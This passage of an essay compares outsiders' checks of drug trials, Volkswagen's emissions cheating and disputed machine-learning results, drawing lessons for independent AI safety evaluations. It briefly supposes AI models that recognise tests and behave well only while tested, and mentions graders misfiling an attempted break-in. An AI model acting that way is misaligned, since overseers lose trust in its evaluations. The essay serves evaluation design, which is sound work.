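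Amgen still says that the data are accurate and that the second judgments were appropriate corrections. This is hard to accept because the trial's charter prohibited changes after the database was locked, and a company official who reviewed one of the avacopan patients before the lock had classified that patient as a non-responder. Without the charter and the signed checklists, the FDA and Amgen might have ended up arguing about nine difficult medical judgments.

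Amgen (2026) also points to more than 70 published studies of Tavneos in ordinary use, and to a new blinded review of the trial's outcomes that it paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to do. But the New England Journal of Medicine retracted the trial's paper in June 2026 at the request of two of its academic authors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*. The European Union revoked the drug's approval in August, as Kansteiner (2026) reports in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*, and Canada is also removing the drug, according to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. In the United States, the drug stays on the market until the company removes it or the FDA's commissioner orders the company to, according to FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* (2026).

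The FDA might have caught the change at the time if a small addition to the rules had required the contractor to send it a hash of the database on the day the database was first locked. The later version would not have matched that hash, so the FDA would have had a reason to ask what happened on those 15 days.

### Study 329 and the published record

Even when a regulator has good data, doctors and patients may see only what the company and its researchers publish. Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for the trial. A 2001 paper by Martin Keller and 21 co-authors concluded that the drug was safe and effective in this age group.

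In *Restoring Study 329*, an outside team (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the company's data using the outcomes the original researchers had chosen before the trial. On a standard depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine, an older antidepressant, and 9.1 on a placebo. Differences that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Neither drug beat the placebo on any outcome chosen in advance. Patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behavior.

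The original study and the reanalysis disagreed about harm partly because they labeled events differently. The reanalysts obtained the original case forms for 34% of the patients, or about 93 people. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the forms let them reclassify some events that the original study had filed under headings such as "mood lability" but that they judged were more accurately called "suicidality". A reader with only the summary tables could not have found these events, just as a reader of an AI system card can't tell whether a grader filed an attempted break-in under "tool error".

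The reanalysis had no dedicated funding and took a great deal of time. The team had to negotiate with GSK, get its analysis plan approved, and work on the company's remote computer system. One member had testified for plaintiffs in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyze GSK's documents. These outside interests are a good reason to publish the data and code, as the team did, so that readers don't have to trust either side.

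Keller and several co-authors rejected the reanalysis and said it was wrong to call their trial misreported, by the standards of the time or by later ones. They have also denied that a ghostwriter wrote the paper. GSK said the new findings on suicidal behavior fitted what doctors already knew and that the drug's label had carried a warning for years.

In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about Study 329. The journal didn't add a formal warning to the article until September 2025, weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

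The FDA never approved Paxil for adolescents, so the misleading paper did harm mainly by influencing doctors, who can legally prescribe a drug for unapproved uses. Regulators and journals still sometimes judge the same trial differently. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, Kennedy shows that a leading psychiatry journal published a trial of another antidepressant as strongly positive after the FDA had judged it negative. He says he spent over 200 hours on FDA, trial and legal documents, but he didn't have to run a trial himself because he could read the FDA's reasoning.

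### The fight over the Tamiflu reports

Getting the documents can be much harder than reading them. Many governments stockpiled oseltamivir, a flu drug that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. In 2006 Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that this conclusion depended largely on one paper that pooled ten company-funded trials, eight of which had never been published in full.

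The Cochrane team asked Roche for the data. Roche at first wanted the researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement, but they refused. It then promised full reports but supplied only parts of them. The team got more through freedom-of-information requests to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator. Meanwhile, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, campaigned for the rest. Roche released the full reports in 2013, about four years after the first request.

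These reports can run to thousands of pages and describe methods, changes and side effects that a journal article leaves out. Cochrane's 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and made some people vomit. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but the effect wasn't significant in the trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose it.

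Roche disputed the review's methods and conclusions. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues published a more favorable analysis in *The Lancet*, with funding from a group that Roche supported. They found that among patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, Tamiflu shortened illness by about a day and reduced hospital admissions by 63%. Cochrane had counted everyone who took the drug, partly because it suspected that Tamiflu could affect the antibody test used to confirm infection. The data narrowed the dispute to which patients to count, a question that other researchers could examine.

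In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. This let later reviewers get many reports without the company's consent, though the agency has sometimes fallen behind in publishing them.

### The road test that exposed Volkswagen

Car makers run most of their own emissions tests too. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify that the car meets Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits, and must retest some cars after they have been on the road. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that the EPA checked only a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory. Neither the manufacturer's tests nor the EPA's revealed anything wrong with Volkswagen's diesels.

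The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on real roads. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. The ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could meet strict American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. It wasn't trying to catch anyone breaking those limits.

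The researchers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them around Californian cities, highways and hills in the spring of 2013. They also tested the two Volkswagens in a state laboratory on the standard certification cycle, in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The table shows the main results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014).

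| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The team had checked its portable equipment against the laboratory's on the Passat, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. The road tests also started with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. The BMW's mostly good results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving. The Passat averaged about six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 km to Seattle and back, but it was below the limit when cruising on flat highway, so a test done only there could have missed the problem.

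Volkswagen had installed software that recognized the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Repeating the official test would have produced the same clean result, whoever paid for it. Yacobucci notes that Europe relied more on government testing before sale and didn't catch Volkswagen either. A neutral body paid to rerun a developer's tests must therefore also be free to change them.

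The study found the discrepancy but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. California's air regulator and the EPA pursued the matter. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall in December 2014. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* covers the notices that followed. The researchers' measurement was cheap and convincing, but the regulators got an answer only because they could keep cars off the market.

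EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles in the United States were affected. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The penalties were about 62,000 times the cost of the study.

### What can replace an equal budget

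The outsiders in these cases succeeded with a tiny fraction of the manufacturer's budget because they had access to records, a promise the company had made in advance, or a test the company didn't control. AI evaluators could use all three, though some would work better than others.

A legal right to data probably transfers best to AI. The FDA got an answer from Amgen in a month, while the Cochrane team spent years asking Roche for reports it had no right to demand. GSK's remote system is a useful precedent for AI transcripts too dangerous to publish, since it let the reanalysts of Study 329 examine patients' data without GSK releasing it to everyone. They could answer their question from the original data, but resolving doubts about what an AI model can do often requires new runs.

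Advance commitments would also work well for AI evaluations. ChemoCentryx's charter didn't prevent the changes, but it let the FDA compare them with what the company had committed to. A developer's register of planned runs would allow the same kind of comparison, provided someone outside the company held a copy.

Surprise tests are harder to arrange for AI models than for cars, because anyone can borrow a car and drive it up a hill without the manufacturer's permission, while testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent. After release, evaluators could buy access anonymously through ordinary accounts so that the developer couldn't give them special treatment. Carder and colleagues suggested that car regulators use "surprise" driving cycles or change the cycles periodically. AI evaluators could likewise keep some tasks secret and replace them often.

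A capable model might still recognize a new test, even if its developer has never seen it. The model could also learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their cheating software on purpose. Investigators found the cheating in Volkswagen's code and got the company to explain it, but an AI developer might not know that its model had learned such a habit and so could not disclose it.

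Penalties help most against lies that somebody can prove. Volkswagen settled with the EPA over defeat devices in 1974, for $120,000, but later used them again. The penalties that followed were large enough to worry any car maker. But ICCT (2015) distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal software from the legal loopholes that let other manufacturers comply with the letter of the rules while their cars polluted much more on the road. A developer that tests its model with a small token budget and truthfully reports a low score is closer to using a loophole. Fines for false statements would do little about that unless the rules also set a minimum testing effort.

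### Why a weak test helps an AI developer

A drug company normally has to show that its drug works. If it recruits too few patients or measures their symptoms badly, the trial will probably fail to show a benefit and the drug won't be approved, so the company has a strong reason to run a good trial. But an AI developer often wants to show that its model can't do something. A small or careless test makes that result more likely, which gives the developer a reason to run a weak test.

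Side effects are a closer comparison, and drug trials are much weaker at detecting them. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of the roughly 166 patients who took avacopan had a particular side effect, the trial could rule out only rates above about 1.8%. When the FDA approved avacopan, it didn't know that the drug might destroy the bile ducts in the liver. By March 2026 it had identified seven such cases among 76 liver injuries with evidence of a link to the drug. Regulators accept some of this uncertainty because they can collect reports after approval and restrict the drug if necessary. That is reasonable for harms that affect patients one at a time, but it would be a poor way to discover that an AI model can help someone start an epidemic.

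Avacopan, sold as Tavneos, also had the same active ingredient in 2026 as in the 2019 trial, so an investigation that took years still concerned the drug people were taking. The FDA took nine months from its first questions about the Tavneos data to propose withdrawing the drug. An AI developer might have replaced its model more than once in that time. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could require developers to keep a working copy of every tested model and scaffold. Investigators could then find out whether an old claim was true, even if they were too late to stop that model's release.

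Cars fall in between, because manufacturers can change a car's software. After the scandal, Volkswagen needed approval for each repair, and regulators considered different models and years separately. They rejected one proposal in January 2016 and approved the first repair a year later. Few AI developers could wait that long for every update. It would be more practical to run a shorter set of tests after each change and a full review after a large one, but somebody would have to decide which changes were large.

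The agreed measure of success is the hardest part to copy. The FDA and ChemoCentryx could settle on remission at 52 weeks because doctors already had a standard score for the disease. Even so, the trial's documents gave conflicting rules about when patients could take extra steroids, and some of the disputed cases depended on those rules. AI evaluators have no comparable score for whether a model would undermine human control. They could still agree in advance on narrower results, such as whether a model takes over a particular network within a stated token limit.

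## Costly machine-learning results that outsiders tried to check

Long before today's large safety tests, machine-learning researchers were arguing about results that few people could afford to repeat. In three well-documented cases, outsiders tried to check such a result from Google or DeepMind, which was then Google's sister company. They confirmed one result, found a mistake in another without training any models, and still haven't settled the third.

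### Go programs that taught themselves

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and learned only by playing itself. Two months later, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In these programs, a neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests moves, and a search explores where those moves lead. The network then trains on the finished games to predict the winner and the moves the search rated highest, which improves play in the next games.

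DeepMind described AlphaZero's method but didn't release the code or the trained networks. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to play the games it learned from and another 64 to train the network. But *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that AlphaGo Zero was easier to copy than the original AlphaGo. The original had needed hundreds of thousands of expert games, which were hard to get, while AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules and a lot of computing power.

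Facebook had enough computing power to try it alone. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports running Facebook's version on about 2,000 GPUs for 16 days. That is roughly 768,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than OpenAI's jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 used, though on an older chip. The program became superhuman after nine days. AlphaZero, which had more hardware, had needed only eight hours to match the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

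An early version of Facebook's program won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Nobody could have reproduced that version exactly, because the team had changed the code during training. The final version, which the team trained from scratch and released, was stronger, so it was very probably superhuman too. Neither version played DeepMind's programs, so Facebook showed that the method works but not that its program was as strong as AlphaZero.

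Tian and colleagues also found that DeepMind's papers omitted the constant that balances exploring new moves against following promising ones, and the one that stops parallel searches from all examining the same move. They had to find good values by experiment. When they changed the second constant from 1 to 0.1, the program won only 22% of its games against the version set to 1. A team that could afford only one training run might have chosen bad values and wrongly concluded that the method didn't work.

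Volunteers took a slower route with Leela Zero, an open-source project that began in 2017, donating time on their own GPUs to train a shared network. The program became superhuman at Go, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that the approach also succeeded in chess, with Leela Chess Zero. But in the spring of 2018, an early version of Facebook's program beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. Leela Zero later trained partly on data from Facebook's networks, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), so the two projects weren't fully independent confirmations.

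That paper introduced another program, KataGo, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as Facebook's and won 246 of 400 games against it in one match. Within about two years of AlphaGo Zero, outsiders had confirmed the result and greatly reduced the computing power needed to repeat it.

### Google's chip layouts

Chip designers have to place macros, large components such as blocks of memory, before they can fill in millions of tiny ones. A poor layout needs longer wires, which can make the chip slower and less efficient. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google researchers reported that a program could match or beat human experts at this job. They published the work in *Nature* in June 2021 and later named the program AlphaChip.

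AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Another method then places the small components in clusters, and AlphaChip receives a penalty for the layout. In the version that critics later tested most thoroughly, the penalty was *W* + *D*/2 + *C*/2, where *W* is wire length, *D* is how crowded the components are and *C* is how congested the wiring would be. AlphaChip tries many layouts and learns to lower the penalty. Google first trained it for 48 hours on 20 sections of chips, and reported that it could then lay out a new section in under six hours.

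The main results covered five sections of Google's TPUs, whose designs are secret. Google released code in January 2022, but outsiders still lacked the data and some of the code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the missing code and tested the program on other designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google's program usually did worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and, over time, keeps fewer of the changes that make it worse.

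Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells design software, raised broader objections in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that the six-hour figure left out the earlier training, that five sections were too few, and that Google had said nothing about the skill or effort of the human designers it compared with its program. He also alleged serious misconduct, which the Google authors deny.

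In September 2023, *Nature* announced in a note that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. Andrew Kahng, who had reviewed the paper and written an admiring commentary for the same issue, retracted the commentary (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). A year later, after a second round of review, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more details of the method. According to the Google authors, an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting".

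Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) set out their full defense that November in *That Chip Has Sailed*, arguing that the San Diego team had tested a weakened version of the program. The team had skipped the training on other chips, and Google's data showed that without it the program took 48 hours to approach what it produced in six hours with it. They also accused Markov of failing to disclose that he had coauthored one of the two critical studies he relied on. Markov's article had by then appeared in a journal as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. The publisher has since attached an expression of concern to the article while investigating its content and disclosures.

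Cheng, Kahng and colleagues in San Diego ran the tests again and answered the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

| Google's objection to the 2023 study | What the team did in the new study |
|---|---|
| It skipped the training on other chips | Started from a trained network that Google released in August 2024, and also tried training its own |
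| It used 26 processes to collect experience, and Google used 512 | Used 256 and allowed more time |
| It used 8 GPUs, and Google used 16 | Kept 8, citing advice in a later paper by Google researchers |
| It stopped training too early | Doubled the usual number of training rounds |
| It used older chip technology | Added designs in 7-nanometer technology, including one Google had published |

Simulated annealing got the lowest penalty in six of nine test cases. It also produced shorter wires than Google's trained program in seven, although Google's program did better on one measure of timing in more than half of the cases. A commercial tool produced shorter wires than Google's program in all nine. On one large design, Google's program used 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing. Google's program also sometimes failed to learn in one run after succeeding in an identical one.

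This is fairly strong evidence that the software Google released doesn't beat well-tuned older methods on public designs, but it doesn't show how well Google's program works on Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that the program's layouts went into three further generations of TPU. They also describe a blind internal test on 20 TPU sections in which the program beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google's license agreements prevent it from publishing comparisons with those tools, so outsiders can't check the test results.

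The chip-design researcher Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that if Google's program really works, Google could run it on public designs and publish the scores, and "we would all be astonished". Google still hadn't published such scores in 2026, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims as of November 2025. Research on the general approach continues, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes Google's original method as slow to learn from its attempts.

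### When an outsider's attempt looks underpowered

The 2023 study changed few minds because each side could explain the failure. Suppose two readers initially think Google's claim is as likely to be true as false, and both expect any attempt to reproduce the result to fail if the claim is false. The first thinks the San Diego team ran a fair test that had only a 20% chance of failing if the claim were true, and should now be 83% sure the claim is false (1/1.2). The second thinks the test was so weak that it had a 90% chance of failing even if the claim were true, and should be only 53% sure (1/1.9). Both readers are reasoning correctly from different judgments of how good the test was.

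More computing power can narrow this gap, and here it wasn't especially expensive. At the cloud prices in the updated study, running Google's trained program on all nine cases would cost about $19,000, not counting restarts. The team also found a cheaper way to show that it was using the program properly. On the design Google had published, the team's run got a penalty of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's reference results, which a badly configured copy would be unlikely to achieve. Simulated annealing did better still on the same design, at 0.750.

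AI evaluators could copy this approach. Before reporting that a model failed a difficult hacking test, an outsider could show that its setup reproduces the developer's published score on an easier one. The two could also agree in advance on a fair token budget, set of tools and number of attempts. In the chip dispute, according to Goldie and colleagues, Google engineers had warned the San Diego team about its limited computing power before the first study came out, but the two sides never agreed on how much would be enough.

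A developer could defend a safety method by calling an outsider's failed replication underpowered, though it can't dismiss an outsider's success that way. If it reported that a new kind of training made its largest model honest, and academics found that the training didn't work on a small model, the developer could reply that the small model wasn't capable enough to benefit.

### The error in the Chinchilla paper

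Epoch AI avoided this problem by checking a calculation instead of repeating an experiment. In 2022, DeepMind published an influential study of how to divide a computing budget between making a language model larger and training it on more text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and built a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

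DeepMind reached its answer in three ways. One of them fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The computing needed is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. According to the formula, error is lowest for a given computing budget when *N* is proportional to that budget raised to the power *a* = β/(α + β). If *a* is one half, the model and its training text should grow at the same rate as the budget increases.

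DeepMind had plotted the individual results in a figure but hadn't published the numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, converted the figure to a format that stores each dot's exact position and color. The position gave the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it, and the color gave its error. They recovered 245 results this way, each with its error accurate to about 0.01, then left out five outliers and fitted the formula again.

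| Quantity | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| *a* | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best number of training tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

With 100 times as much computing, the best model would be about 8 times larger under DeepMind's value of *a* and about 11 times larger under Epoch AI's. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with its other two methods, so a careful reader could have noticed without recovering the data that the third method was inconsistent with them.

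DeepMind also reported a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for *a*, from 0.454 to 0.455. With 240 results, Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of results, an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 trained models (50² × 240).

Besiroglu and colleagues found one cause in the paper's source files, where comments gave β as 0.2849. The published paper had rounded this to 0.28, which raises the last term of the formula by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The other cause was in DeepMind's fitting program, which averaged the errors across the models instead of adding them up. This made each improvement look so small that the program stopped too soon. One of DeepMind's lead authors publicly confirmed this within about a month of the first version of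 Epoch AI's paper.

Correcting the error strengthened DeepMind's main conclusion, because all three methods now agreed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the advice still held after various changes to the analysis. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 results from another of DeepMind's figures. It estimated *a* at about 0.50 and confirmed that the interval should have been much wider. None of these checks could show whether DeepMind had trained its models properly, but the reanalysis didn't require a budget like DeepMind's.

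### What let outsiders settle a question

Facebook's Go result was easier to check because everyone agreed on what success meant, and its program either beat professionals or didn't. Chip designers care about wire length, power, timing and more, and no method was best on all of them. The penalty that Google's program learned to lower also poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip. In one test by Cheng and colleagues, it had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.05 with the worst timing problem. Each side could therefore point to a measure that favored it. AI evaluators have the same problem with claims that a model is well aligned.

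Outsiders also need the right data, but sometimes a little is enough. Epoch AI needed only the points plotted in a figure, while the San Diego team still lacks the 20 chip sections Google used for training. Google says the team has ignored more than ten requests for files Google needs to repeat some of the 2023 tests. AI developers could make checks like Epoch AI's easier by publishing the task, token budget and outcome of each run. Outsiders can recalculate little from a single percentage in a system card. But if a card reported a 30% success rate with a margin of 3 points, a reader could work out that this takes about 900 independent runs and ask whether the developer had done that many.

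A missing detail is less serious if the outsider can afford to experiment. Facebook could afford to try several values for the constants DeepMind had left out. A university testing an AI agent may have money for only one setup, so a missing token limit or tool description could make it impossible for the university to check the developer's result. Differences in setup can also lead two careful teams to publish very different scores for the same model, as OpenAI and Epoch AI did for o3.

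The original authors can often settle a question fastest, if they want to. DeepMind's author could explain the early stopping because he knew what the fitting program had done, and admitting it did the company little harm since the main conclusion survived. Google had more to lose because the dispute involved a prominent paper, a lawsuit by a researcher it had fired, and its reputation in chip design. An AI developer whose safety claim is in doubt is usually in a position closer to Google's, so outsiders shouldn't count on a quick and candid explanation.
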